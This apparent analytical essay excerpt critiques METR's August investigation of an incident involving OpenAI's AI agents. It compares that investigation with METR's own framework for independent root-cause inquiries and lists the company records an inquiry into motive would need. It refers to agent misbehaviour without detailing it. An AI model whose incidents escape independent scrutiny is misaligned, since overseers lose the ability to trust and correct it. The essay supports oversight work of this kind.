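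A gentler tone probably does little harm in a report about AI agents. Emphasis matters more in a report about motive, because a sentence such as "The committee never discussed the failed tests" will affect readers very differently on page 1 than on page 60. Readers of the August report know that the relationship affected some choices but can't tell which. An evaluator could reduce this problem by giving someone outside both organisations a copy of every draft it sends to the company, and publishing a count of the changes that followed, divided into factual corrections, redactions and changes of emphasis. METR could have done this for the August report, since it sent OpenAI at least three substantially different versions, on 1, 7 and 19 August.

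### METR's standard for a full investigation

METR had already described what a more thorough inquiry would involve. On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, it published a framework for investigating serious incidents caused by AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. METR wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. The August investigation met only part of this standard:

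| METR's framework | The August investigation |
| --- | --- |
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Use complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Find out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Out of scope |
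| Search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally retrain without parts of it | Causes in training were out of scope |
| Judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes | Out of scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with publication four weeks after the agreement |

METR allowed for narrower first investigations that give the public basic facts quickly, and the August report is a reasonable example. But it shouldn't be the last investigation of the incident. Mother Jones reports that in November, OpenAI agreed to a new assessment by METR but acknowledged that it would be less extensive than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October.

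Even a full investigation under the July framework would leave most questions about OpenAI's intentions open. The "motives" it covers are the agents', and its main question about the developer is whether the planned fixes would work. Someone investigating the company would need different records: the 27 June ticket and its list of recipients, the 7 July approval to resume testing, staff messages from 16 to 21 July, and OpenAI's internal discussion of which dates and questions to give METR.

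Without those records, a careful evaluator could write something like this about the restart: "OpenAI states that its responders had linked the activity to a message board by 27 June, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board in early July. We have not checked either statement, and we do not know who approved the restart or what they knew."
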